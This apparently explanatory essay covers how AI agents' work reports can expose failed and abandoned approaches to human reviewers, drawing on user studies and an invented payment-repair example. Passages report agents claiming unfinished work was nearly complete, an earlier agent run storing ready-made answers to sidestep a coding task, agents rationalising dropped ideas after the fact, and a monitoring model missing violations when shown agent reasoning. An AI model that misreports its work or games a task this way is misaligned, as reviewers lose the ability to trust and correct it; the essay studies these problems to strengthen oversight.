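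| Would it change what the reviewer does next? | Yes for the unique tag, because the engineer could supply the credential and send the work back. |

An abandoned approach should be flagged if it produced evidence against the submitted work or left a side effect that is still in place. Without that entry, the engineer could accept a wrong or unsafe repair. An approach that was only deferred should be flagged if the reviewer would have expected it or could act on it. Flagging every deferred approach would mean 22 entries for a typical Atlas run. Under these rules, the payment report needs two entries, or three if the fourth candidate's flaw is real.

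The agent lacks information about which approaches the engineer expects. The engineer could list a few when assigning the task, or a second model without access to the run could generate some.

Software can help find failures that count against the result. Liu and colleagues took 23 research records and added to each a claim that relied on an approach the same record listed as a dead end. An AI auditor caught all 23 contradictions and rated 22 of them critical, but it lowered its scores less than its rubric required, so a reviewer should see the findings as well as the score. These contradictions were fairly easy to find because each record contained both the claim and the dead end. It would be harder to notice that two versions of the payment code share a weakness.

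### What can stay unflagged

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 165 website tasks, such as finding a shop's best-selling products. In each failed run, human reviewers looked for the first consequential error, defined as the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the agent's chance of finishing within its remaining steps. They did not label a harmless exploratory step as an error just because it brought no immediate progress.

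By that standard, the payment agent's 23 network timeouts can stay in the log, along with any searches that found nothing and any mistyped commands it corrected. Discarded candidates can stay there too if they failed for reasons that don't affect the sixth candidate, since the count line already includes them.

Exploration is harmful if it uses up the budget. In the best-performing set-up, unfinished exploration and scrolling back and forth were among the most common problems in the 102 failed runs. If the payment agent had spent seven of its nine hours on one hopeless idea, the engineer might want to know, because the agent would have had little time left to test the repair it submitted.

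The definition is less useful for choosing what to include. Changing the timeout setting didn't reduce the payment agent's chance of finishing, and putting off the unique tag wasn't an error. Gan and colleagues wanted to explain why runs had failed, while the engineer is judging a run that seems to have succeeded.

### What each entry should contain

A dead-end entry from the research record Liu and colleagues kept of their own project shows how the format works. After the team added more material to its records, its AI readers got worse at answering questions about failed approaches. The team suspected that boilerplate code was crowding out the failure history.

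| Field | Content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Cutting the code alone doesn't restore accuracy on questions about failures |
| Provenance | Suggested by the AI |
| Timestamp | 14 March 2026 |
| Hypothesis | Removing boilerplate code will bring accuracy back to about 80% |
| Failure mode | Accuracy stayed at 57.5%, although the code shrank to about a third of its size |
| Lesson | Even about 200 lines of extra text can put the failure history out of reach |

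The entry gives the expected result, the actual result and the interpretation separately, so a reader can disagree with the interpretation. Here a reader might well disagree, because if cutting two-thirds of the code made no difference, perhaps the code wasn't the problem. The lesson is still based on the crowding theory, with the added assumption that even a little extra text does the damage, but the entry gives no test of that assumption.

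The provenance field can also mark an idea as the researcher's own, as something the AI carried out, or as an AI suggestion that the researcher revised. An AI suggestion keeps its label until the researcher confirms it. In the payment report, such a label would show whether the engineer had forbidden an approach or the agent had given it up by itself.

Luo (2026), in *XScientist*, describes a similar system that stores research as a graph of experiment states, including bugs, discarded branches and repaired versions. (It also calls its exported files an Agent-Native Research Artifact, the name of Liu and colleagues' format, but the layout is different.) Each failed state can keep its code, terminal output and measurements. For a repair, the system records four things:

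- the issue that prompted it
- the file or other item that changed
- the checks that the system reran
- any new risks that the repair introduced

These fields would suit the timeout setting well. XScientist also records each correction as a new entry that supersedes the old one, and both remain readable. If the payment agent first marked the unique tag as ruled out and later changed it to deferred, the engineer could see the change.

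XScientist can still lose an abandoned branch if someone deletes the only reference to it, and it can't recover an event that nobody recorded. A person who controls the whole system could also write a false history consistent enough to pass every check. Luo made six damaged copies of each of 20 real experiments, and the checks caught all 120. Ordinary Git, the version-control tool most programmers use, also caught them all, but it reported only which files had changed, not what was wrong. Luo didn't test whether XScientist helps a human reviewer.

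An entry in a work report can borrow from both formats, as long as it adds how far the agent got and what someone would need to continue. The settings in this example are invented.

| Field | Unique tag | Timeout setting |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Attach a unique tag to each payment request | Wait longer before repeating a request |
| Status | Deferred | Ruled out |
| Extent | No code written | One candidate, one test run |
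| Reason, with a link to the log | No credential for the provider's system | The test suite failed |
| Left behind | Nothing | Timeout is 60 seconds instead of 10 |
| Next step | Supply a test credential | Restore the setting and rerun the suite |

As with the counts, the harness should fill in the approach's extent and anything it left behind. Gan and colleagues' reviewers likewise relied first on the state of the website, then on screenshots and the results of actions. They also read the agent's notes to itself, but never let them override what they could observe. In some failed runs, the agent wrote that the task was nearly complete although it had never saved the form.

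### Alternatives considered and patch notes

Programmers already write about approaches they didn't take. In 2020, the engineer Malte Ubl wrote that design documents at Google usually have a section called "alternatives considered", which explains the trade-offs that led the author to choose one design over the others. Under Python's rules, a proposal to change the language should include a section on rejected ideas, partly so that people don't keep raising the same ones.

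These sections mainly cover approaches that a reader would expect. They are a good model for the unique tag but a poor one for the timeout setting. Authors usually write a design document before they build anything, so a rejected design leaves nothing behind. Authors also want approval, which tempts them to list alternatives that are easy to dismiss, and an agent could do the same.

By convention, when Linux kernel developers send a new version of a patch (a proposed change to the code), they add notes on what has changed since the previous version. They put these notes below a line of three dashes. Reviewers can read the notes while deciding whether to accept the patch, and Git drops them when a maintainer applies it, so they don't clutter the project's permanent record.

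Patch notes cover only the versions a developer sent. They omit what the developer tried and discarded beforehand, which is the information an agent's reviewer is missing. They are a better model for a second handover, because if the engineer sends the payment repair back, the next report should begin with what changed since the last one.

### Fourteen researchers and two displays

Suh and colleagues' system, Atlas, displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and clicking a branch shows the recorded reason.

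They tested it with 14 researchers, who each supplied two questions from their own work for an agent to investigate. Each researcher then had about 20 minutes to review each run, one in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat pane and a document viewer. The standard workspace contained the full transcript, including the agent's notes on what it had deferred or ruled out.

| Median rating | Atlas | Standard workspace |
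|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7, higher is better) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7, higher is better) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

Thirteen of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas, and all 14 felt more confident about choosing their next steps. Eight used the abandoned paths as a list of things to try. One noticed that the agent had proposed four or five hypotheses but tested only two, and picked two of the untested ones for follow-up experiments.

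These are ratings, and Suh and colleagues note that they did not measure whether Atlas helps people check work more accurately. Some of the difference may have other causes. Atlas also offered six ways to arrange the run's papers and results, and the runs reviewed in it happened to be smaller, averaging 151 items compared with 190. Unlike an engineer reviewing the payment repair, participants were also told to look for moments when the agent had ruled something out, and one of the three transparency questions was whether they could tell which directions it had not pursued.

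The one clear case of someone catching a mistake came from the six participants who went on using Atlas for about a week. One of them had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

### Weak entries

The Atlas runs have many deferred options partly because the agent's instructions asked for them. The agent worked in five-step cycles, and the instructions asked for two or three deferred options in each of two steps. With about 16 steps per run, this alone would produce 13 to 19 of the 22 deferred options. The instructions also told the agent to generate exactly four hypotheses per cycle and test two. The participant who picked up the two untested hypotheses had probably found ideas that the agent dropped to stay within a quota.

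Liu and colleagues' software also requires at least one dead end in each research record it creates from a finished paper, even though many papers don't mention any. Its instructions forbid inventing results, so an agent might be unable to follow both rules. A work report should let the agent write "none" when it has no dead ends to report.

An agent that writes its whole report in the morning may also invent a reason afterwards, since it can easily supply a sensible explanation for something it dropped at 2 a.m. without much thought. The harness can't determine the agent's motives, but it can keep the agent's original entries and show when each was written. Even an entry written at the time may leave out the reasoning. During the week of further use, two Atlas users looked for the reason for a decision and found only what the agent had done.

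"Ruled out" is the easiest label to misuse. In Suh and colleagues' invented example, the agent rules out a research direction because the question was "underspecified given the available literature". An underspecified question is not evidence against the idea, so "deferred" would be the right label. Their instructions to the real agent were more careful. The agent had to treat a crashed experiment as an equipment fault, not a result about the hypothesis. If it tested an easy hypothesis instead of one more central to the goal, it had to list the central one as deferred and explain why.

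Sometimes the check is wrong. In Gan and colleagues' best-performing set-up, the automatic evaluator marked 114 of the 165 runs as failures, but human reviewers found that 12 of these had completed the task. An agent that relied on that evaluator would have ruled out some approaches that worked.

A single failed try is weak evidence against an approach even when the check works, because the agent may have carried out a good idea badly. Suppose the engineer thinks an approach is as likely to be sound as not. Suppose also that the agent implements a sound approach correctly 30% of the time and that every version of an unsound approach is wrong. Keep the payment suite's earlier failure rates, 5% for right code and 70% for wrong. The probability of one failed test run is then:

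- if the approach is sound, 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 50.5%
- if the approach is unsound, 70%

One failure therefore lowers the chance that the approach is sound only from 50% to 42%. It would take seven failed versions, each written independently and tested once, to bring it below 10%. A single failure is much stronger evidence against the version of the code that the agent tested, lowering its chance of being right from 15% to about 1%. So an entry should give the extent of the attempt as well as the status. In the payment report, the engineer can see from "one candidate, one test run" that waiting longer may still be a sound idea.

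### What failure records do for the next attempt

Liu and colleagues argue that passing failure records on to the next agent saves money. Their 24,008 runs covered 228 tasks of very different difficulty, and a run counted as failed if it ended below the task's reference score. The failure rate was 73.4% on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on a set of simple, well-defined tasks. By their median figure, a failed run used 113 times as many tokens as a successful one, but much of that gap must arise because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. A better guide to the possible saving is that 14.4% of all tokens went to failed runs that rediscovered what other agents had already found.

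Liu and colleagues had two agents work on the five research tasks mentioned earlier. Both agents started from the same working solution and tried to improve it within eight hours and $50. One had a polished write-up of that solution, and the other had a record that included failures from earlier runs. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference score, so neither agent could copy a winning answer.

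With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the failure record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. It finished ahead on three and behind on two. On one task, the agent without the record tried an approach after 19 minutes, gave it up, and tried it again almost six hours later, having forgotten that the approach had failed. The other agent's record listed that approach as a dead end.

One of the two defeats was on a task to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The agent with the record had a good score after 11 minutes, while its rival took 37 minutes to get any score. The rival then noticed that the input numbers were small enough to store in a quarter of the space, and it won with a design based on this. The agent with the record briefly had the same idea but didn't pursue it. It stayed with the design recommended in the record and treated the best score there as roughly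 the limit.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the two lost tasks with the older Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record won both. They suggest that a record helps most when the agent couldn't have found better ideas by itself. This is plausible but rests on very few runs.

The wording of an entry matters because it can lead later agents to adopt a questionable shortcut, as happened in another of the tasks. Agents had to build a program that gets GPT-3.5 to write solutions to programming problems. An earlier run instead stored ready-made answers to problems it recognised, and scored 0.097, below the reference score of 0.127. The record described this as a promising direction that needed more work, and the next agent adopted it within ten minutes. After four and a half hours, its program solved 78 of the 165 problems, compared with 21 for the reference solution. A reviewer might well reject this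 result, since stored answers sidestep the task.

It is an open question whether abandoned approaches anchor human readers in the same way. The Atlas participants felt more confident about their next steps, but nobody checked whether those steps were good, or whether the participants would have had better ideas without the list. An engineer who reads about the unique tag may stop looking for a third option, and one who reads "ruled out" may dismiss a sound idea that the agent implemented badly.

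Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with the kind of model that made the attempt, so that a more capable later model can discount it. The label could also help people, because "an older model tried this once" is easier to overrule than "this doesn't work". Before opening the list, the engineer could also write down what they would have tried.

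## How can a report lead from a short summary down to the full log?

The count line and the two entries for the payment repair total under 200 words, while the full log has 180,000. A report can connect them by showing the engineer the essentials first and letting them open more detail in stages, where they want it. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure.

The idea is much older than AI agents. The designers of the Xerox Star, an office computer released in 1981, hid rarely changed settings until the user asked for them. In 1984 John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers, at IBM, blocked the advanced functions of a word processor and found that beginners learned the basics faster. In 1996 Ben Shneiderman, who studies how people use computers, gave a similar rule for displaying data: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand.

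The designer of a layered report should assume that the engineer will read only the part that is open by default. Hiding a menu option is fairly safe, because someone who wants to print on both sides of the paper will look for the setting, but a reviewer can't look for a failure they don't know about. Whatever the report collapses by default may therefore stay closed. In the study of security warnings described earlier, 10 of the 16 programmers never opened the deeper explanation.

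The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen warned in 2006 that people tend to get lost when a design has more than two levels. The layout below has four, so it needs links that go straight from a claim to the log.

### Four layers

| Layer | What belongs in it | Who or what supplies it | Size for the payment repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | What the agent delivered, with warnings, untested requirements and counts | The agent describes the result, and the harness supplies the rest where it can | About 100 words |
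| Flagged approaches | One entry for each abandoned approach that could affect the reviewer's decision | The agent, with the extent and side effects from the harness | 2 entries |
| Condensed timeline | One line for each stage of the run, including stages that came to nothing | A model writes the lines, and the harness adds times and links | 40 lines |
| Log | Every message, command, output and error | The harness | 180,000 words |

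The agent's description of the result should cover what the reviewer can't easily get from the work itself. In July 2026 the software engineer Kenton Varda banned AI-written descriptions of code changes from his team (quoted in Willison 2026). The descriptions listed details that anyone could see in the code but didn't explain more broadly what the code was doing.

The condensed timeline helps the engineer find their way around the log. It should cover the whole run, with each line covering a range of log entries and no gaps between the ranges. If the payment log has 2,400 entries (an invented figure), each of the 40 lines covers 60 on average. If the timeline jumps from entry 1,310 to entry 1,420, the engineer can see that entries are missing, which they might not notice in a list of highlights.

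Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a similar set of layers for an agent to read. Their system repeatedly tests a coding agent, works out why it failed and edits its harness. One document gives an overview of all the tasks, a separate report analyses each task, and the editing agent can check the reports against the original logs. Each report includes whether the task passed, which helps keep its conclusions consistent with the outcome. Over ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The layers were only one part of the system, so the gain doesn't show how much they helped. An agent may also open files that a busy person would skip.

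That system also restricted the editing agent to changing files in its own workspace, and the agent could read the run records but not alter them. The same restrictions would suit any work report, because a link to the log is of little use if the agent that wrote the report can also rewrite the log.

### What has to stay visible

Anything that could make the reviewer reject the work belongs in the part that is always open:

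- failed checks on the submitted version, in order
- changes that the run left behind outside the delivered work
- requirements that the agent didn't meet or didn't test
- unexplained evidence against the result
- the number of items under each collapsed heading, even if it is zero

The entry for the unique tag can stay closed, because the engineer can accept or reject the sixth candidate without reading it. But its heading should read "Deferred: unique tag, needs a credential", since few people would open an entry called "Other approaches".

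A dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 shows why the wording of a collapsed line matters. Anthropic had changed the default display to show lines such as "Read 3 files" instead of the file names. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, defended the change on the technology forum Hacker News as progressive disclosure. He said that agents now ran for minutes, hours or even days, and that users often complained of overwhelming output. He also said the team had tried the new display internally for over a month and most users preferred it, but it had "missed the mark" for some.

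One of them was a chief technology officer who needed the file names only for the first few seconds of a task. In a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" can belong to different parts of the business, and the names showed whether Claude was looking in the right place. Another user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number of files.

A user who relies on a screen reader, which reads text aloud, had a more serious objection. Sighted users can skim a long display, but this user has to listen to every line: "The text is either spoken to me or it doesn't exist." The user therefore had to choose between hearing too little and hearing everything.

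Cherny's team reworked the tool's "verbose" mode to show file names without most of the other detail. Anthropic has since made the full transcript searchable. The default display has also become more condensed. Calls to some outside services now collapse to a line such as "Called slack 3 times", according to Anthropic, and summaries of the model's thinking are off by default.

The summary line "Read 3 files" gives the number of files but leaves out their names, which would give someone a reason to open the line. Writing "3 test runs" in the payment report would be the same mistake, because "Failed, failed, passed" gives the results and takes up no more space.

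US rules require a listed company's financial auditors to identify every significant finding in an "engagement completion document", which sits above their working papers, the detailed record of what they tested. The document must either explain each finding fully or refer to the papers that do. Before the firm issues its opinion, a second, independent reviewer reads the document and confirms with the partner in charge that no significant matter remains unresolved.

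The standard limits the auditors' discretion over what is significant by listing several kinds of finding, including corrections to the accounts, disagreements within the audit team and serious difficulty in carrying out a test. Auditors must also keep any information that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant matter. The payment agent's missing credential resembles the difficulty in carrying out a test, and the two failed test runs contradict the agent's conclusion. Such a list makes convenient omissions harder, though the people who did the work still decide what fits it. For an agent's report, the harness could apply some of the rules itself, such as "list every failed check on the submitted version".

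Drug manufacturers also check some parts of an audit trail more often than others. Under FDA's 2018 guidance, if a regulation specifies when staff must review certain data, they should check the history of changes to those data at the same time, such as before each batch release. If no regulation sets the timing, the company decides how often to check based on how critical the data are, what controls exist and how the product could be affected. The shop could likewise have someone check the log entries on tests, submitted files and live settings at every handover, and sample the rest once a month.

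The shop should also validate its automatic warnings, as MHRA requires for exception reports. Someone would plant a failing test and a changed setting in a practice run, then check whether both appear at the top of the report.

### From a claim to its log entry

An engineer who reads that the test suite failed twice should be able to open the output of the first failure with one click. Otherwise they have to search the log, and most won't bother. In the study of security warnings, programmers used links to the code far more often than they opened the deeper explanation.

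The link should lead to something the harness recorded, such as test output or the contents of a file. In the pizza order described earlier, a screenshot of the basket would have revealed the participant's mistake, whereas a link to the log's description of the basket would have reinforced it.

*From Watching to Steering* describes VibeTrace, a tool that puts such links into a diagram. It divides a run into one card per subtask, and each card shows the agent's actions in order with the total time and cost. Failed actions are red. Selecting an action opens the matching part of the log. The designers first interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents, who doubted summaries written by agents and preferred a display based on recorded actions.

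In the 20-person test mentioned earlier, participants answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with ordinary terminal output. They took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 with terminal output.

One user had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the results as a web page. The diagram showed three red steps. The user opened them and found that in the first, a search service had refused requests because there were too many, which had done no harm. The other two had stopped the agent from producing the page. The agent had no permission to use the tool that writes files, and had tried to put its notes into a single command that was too long to run.

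Red marks would draw attention to the payment agent's failed test runs, but not to the timeout setting. The command that changed the setting worked, so it would look like any other successful step. Such a display would need a separate mark for changes that remain after the run.

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser tool for reviewing agents that normally run in a terminal. Its history view highlights failed attempts and recoveries differently, so a reader can tell which errors the agent recovered from. For code changes, it lists the affected files and lets the reviewer open each one to see the change in context. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on three tasks, one involving a plan and two involving emails. They ran no controlled user study, so there is no evidence yet on whether the history view helps people find failures.

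Google's coding platform Antigravity relies less on the log. Google (2025) introduced it with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". Artifacts are things the agent produces for the user to inspect, including task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* explains that users can inspect them separately from the low-level logs. Users can also comment on artifacts, as they would on a shared document, while the agent keeps working.

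Google describes artifacts as "the necessary and sufficient context" for reviewing an agent's work. A browser recording of a successful purchase would be better evidence for the payment repair than the agent's word. But none of the artifacts Google lists is a record of failed attempts, so they would not be sufficient for reviewing the payment repair unless one of them also listed the failures.

### Two tests of shorter displays

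After studying people using an ordinary log, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran two tests of shorter displays. In each test, 12 participants from a large technology firm judged whether an agent's answer to a question was correct.

The first test compared three summaries, which the researchers made by hand from real runs:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written explanation with citations, in which underlined phrases opened screenshots
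- a checklist of the task's requirements, ticked if the agent had met them, followed by the assumptions it had made

The full log was available beside each summary.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The figures for wrong answers work out to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier. The checklist took longer, and participants using it checked the original log more often.

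Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart made this mistake easy because it showed a sensible sequence of actions but not whether the agent had carried out each one properly. A condensed timeline could have the same effect, so it should come after the warnings.

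The checklist could show what the agent had failed to find. One participant preferred it for that reason and said the other two displays suggested confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any". Two participants used the list of assumptions to find errors. When eight participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the original log still came first, although on average the group liked it least.

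For the second test, the researchers built the checklist into the log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

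| | Ordinary log | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two judgements out of 48, and neither involved catching a wrong answer. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the checklist.

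The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less sure than people who accepted a right one, but with the checklist the two groups were about equally sure. An engineer who feels uneasy might run one more test or ask a colleague. The better-looking checklist seems to have removed that unease, even though people still accepted some wrong answers.

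The samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the log wrongly recorded it as complete. Participants also tended to check the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. A work report could reserve ticks for requirements that an independent check has confirmed and mark the rest "agent's claim, unchecked". Nobody seems to have tested whether that would make reviewers more careful.

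The links got people to look at the log. All 12 participants used its text at some point, compared with half of those in the previous test.

### Checking the timeline by sampling

A model writes the condensed timeline, so some of its lines may misdescribe the log. Suppose 3 of the 40 lines in the payment report are wrong, and the engineer opens n lines at random to compare them with the log entries behind them. The chance of opening at least one of the wrong lines is

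1 − C(37, n) / C(40, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Lines opened | Chance of opening at least one wrong line |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 25 | 95% |

Opening five lines and finding nothing wrong is weak reassurance, since a timeline with three wrong lines would pass the same check two times in three. The engineer may also fail to recognise a wrong line. If they recognise only 70% of wrong lines, opening ten lines exposes a problem 44% of the time instead of 59%.

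An engineer with one repair to approve would do better to choose which lines to open, as with spot checks of the log. They could open every line about tests on the submitted version or changes to live settings, which might be six or seven of the 40.

Random checks are more likely to find an error when they cover many reports. If the shop opens five random lines in each of ten reports, and each report has three wrong lines out of 40, the chance of opening at least one wrong line rises to 98%. A program should pick the lines after the timeline is finished. A second model could also compare all 40 lines with the log, as Yang and colleagues' detector does with the claims in a report, and the engineer could start with the lines it flags.

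### The payment report in full

The complete report below uses the counts and settings from earlier. The log has the invented 2,400 entries, and the clock times and entry numbers are invented too. This is the part that is always open:

> **Result:** The agent rewrote the code that handles repeated payment requests. The full test suite passed on its last run (log 2,344).
>
> **Warning:** The suite failed twice on the same code before it passed, and the agent recorded no cause (log 2,268 and 2,301).
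>
> **Warning:** The shop now waits 60 seconds instead of 10 before repeating a payment request. A discarded candidate changed this setting, and the agent did not restore it (log 702).
>
> **Not tested:** Real payments.
>
> **Counts:** 6 candidates, 5 discarded. 3 test runs on the submitted candidate: failed, failed, passed. 23 automatic retries, all for network timeouts. 0 parallel runs discarded. 9 hours, $38.
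>
> **Collapsed below:** 2 abandoned approaches, 40 timeline lines, 2,400 log entries.

The engineer can read this in about half a minute. The two abandoned approaches appear as headings, each of which opens to a short entry:

> **The unique tag is deferred because it needs a credential.** The agent considered attaching a unique tag to each payment request but wrote no code, because it had no credential for the provider's system. Continuing requires a test credential (log 1,130). **The longer wait is ruled out, but the setting is still changed.** The agent tried waiting longer before repeating a request. It tested one candidate once, and the suite failed. Cleaning up requires restoring the setting to 10 seconds and rerunning the suite (log 702 to 731).

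Five of the 40 timeline lines look like this:

| Time | Stage | Log entries |
|---|---|---|
| 23:40 | Candidate 2: longer wait before repeating a request. Suite failed. Setting left at 60 seconds. | 702–731 |
| 01:15 | Considered a unique tag. Stopped for lack of a credential. | 1,118–1,130 |
| 04:50 | Candidate 6: first test run failed. | 2,251–2,268 |
| 05:10 | Candidate 6, unchanged: second test run failed. | 2,269–2,301 |
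| 05:35 | Candidate 6, unchanged: third test run passed. | 2,302–2,344 |

The engineer should probably click first on log entry 2,268, the output of the first failed test run. If the payment provider's test system was refusing connections, that failure is only weak evidence against the repair. If a test recorded a second charge, the engineer should send the work back, perhaps with the credential for the unique tag.

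In either case, they should restore the original timeout before anyone runs the suite again. All three test runs on the sixth candidate still used the longer timeout, and the repair may not pass without it.

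## Does showing failures bias reviewers or make agents less candid?

The payment report opens with two warnings, so the engineer learns about the failed tests before reading the repaired code and may judge the code more harshly than it deserves. Opening with warnings may also change what agents report, if agents that admit failures have their work rejected more often.

### Reviewers who know about an earlier rejection

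Nobody seems to have tested how a list of an agent's failed attempts changes a reviewer's verdict. The closest evidence comes from scientific conferences, some of which ask authors to declare whether another conference has already rejected their paper. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on how this disclosure affects inexperienced reviewers.

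The researchers recruited students and recent graduates, mostly from five leading US universities, by offering the best reviewers a place in the reviewer pool of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Each participant reviewed one of 19 papers, which had a short checklist on the first page. For half the participants, the checklist included a line stating that another major conference, NeurIPS, had rejected the paper in 2019. The participants didn't know that the study was testing the effect of this line. The researchers collected 133 usable reviews.

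| Score | Average difference when the reviewer saw the line | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (10-point scale) | −0.78 | −1.30 to −0.24 |
| Quality (5-point scale) | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.23 |
| Clarity (5-point scale) | −0.44 | −0.68 to −0.19 |
| Significance (5-point scale) | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
| Originality (5-point scale) | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.03 |
| Reviewer's own confidence (5-point scale) | −0.01 | −0.20 to 0.17 |

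By the researchers' main test, the difference in originality was not statistically significant.

Three-quarters of a point is a small effect, but it could matter for borderline papers. Stelmakh and colleagues note that at an earlier ICML, papers averaging 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33. One reviewer can create that gap by lowering their score by one point.

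The participants were novices, and the researchers warn against assuming that senior reviewers would react the same way. The line also didn't give a reason for the rejection or mention any changes made since. The payment report gives the engineer much more information, which might reduce the bias or might just add to it.

### When is it fair to mark work down for past failures?

Stelmakh and colleagues take no position on whether the bias is desirable. Rejected papers are probably worse on average than new ones, so a reviewer could reasonably expect less of them before reading. The lower clarity scores are harder to defend, because a reviewer can judge a paper's clarity by reading it, and somebody else's rejection adds very little information about that.

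A reviewer may also count the same failure twice. Suppose the history of a repair justifies odds of 3 to 1 against it, and an unbiased reading of the code would favour it by 4 to 1. Together they make the repair 57% likely to be right. But if the history also makes the reviewer read the code suspiciously, the same code may seem to favour the repair by only 1.5 to 1, and the reviewer's estimate drops to 33%.

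By the earlier calculation, the two failed tests on the submitted code are a much stronger reason to doubt the repair than the five discarded candidates. The discarded candidates matter less the more the engineer checks the repair directly.

Marking this repair down for its failed attempts is also unfair when the engineer compares it with one from an agent that doesn't list its failures, or with one a colleague wrote by hand. The colleague probably also threw away a few drafts that nobody counted.

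### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it fail

The engineer might even stop giving such repairs to agents, which would be a mistake if the alternative were worse. People do make this mistake with simpler systems. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. The task was to predict how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants could tie a cash bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. Some had first seen a series of the model's forecasts alongside the right answers.

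The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline rankings. But in all four studies that made the comparison, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Most participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human. In three of the four studies, even those who saw the model win were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts.

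Some loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, the model ranked about 6 of the 50 states exactly right. People who hadn't seen any forecasts expected about 30, and those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own expected about 16. But seeing the model's mistakes also made people overestimate its average error by more. They guessed 6.5 places, compared with 5.1 among people who hadn't seen any forecasts, and the real figure was about 4.3.

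An engineer who expects a good agent to succeed on its first try may overreact to five discarded fixes, especially if the report doesn't show how many are typical for that kind of repair.

Participants in these studies saw errors in the model's final answers, whereas an agent has already dealt with most of the failures in its log before the handover. People may be more forgiving of those failures. The engineer can also edit the repair or send it back, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) reports that people will use algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

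### Can a long history win too much trust?

Six candidates and nine hours of work make the payment agent look persistent, but they don't show that the repair works. People tend to treat effort as a sign of quality. In a 2004 experiment by Justin Kruger and colleagues, readers rated the same poem more highly if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than four. In the display tests described earlier, some participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

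The evidence about AI reviewers is more direct. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check the logs of another, GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19% of the logs that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning.

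The reasoning may have made the violations sound justified. But OpenAI hasn't published the number of logs or explained why the checker did worse, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. Exame also mentions other tests in which a checker that read the reasoning found problems it missed when it saw only the actions.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on people. Researchers could give groups of reviewers the same faulty repair with no history, a short list of relevant failures, or a long list of irrelevant ones. If reviewers were more likely to accept the repair with the long list than with no history, length alone would be increasing their trust. If the AI result carries over to people, my guess is that the agent's explanations increase trust rather than its counts, but the experiment would have to separate the two.

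### Judging the result before opening the history

Forensic laboratories have a remedy for a similar problem. DNA from a crime scene is often degraded or mixed, and an analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may read an unclear signal as a match. In 2008 a group led by the biologist Dan Krane proposed sequential unmasking, in which the analyst records an interpretation of the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. A later version lets analysts revise their first judgement if they document the change.

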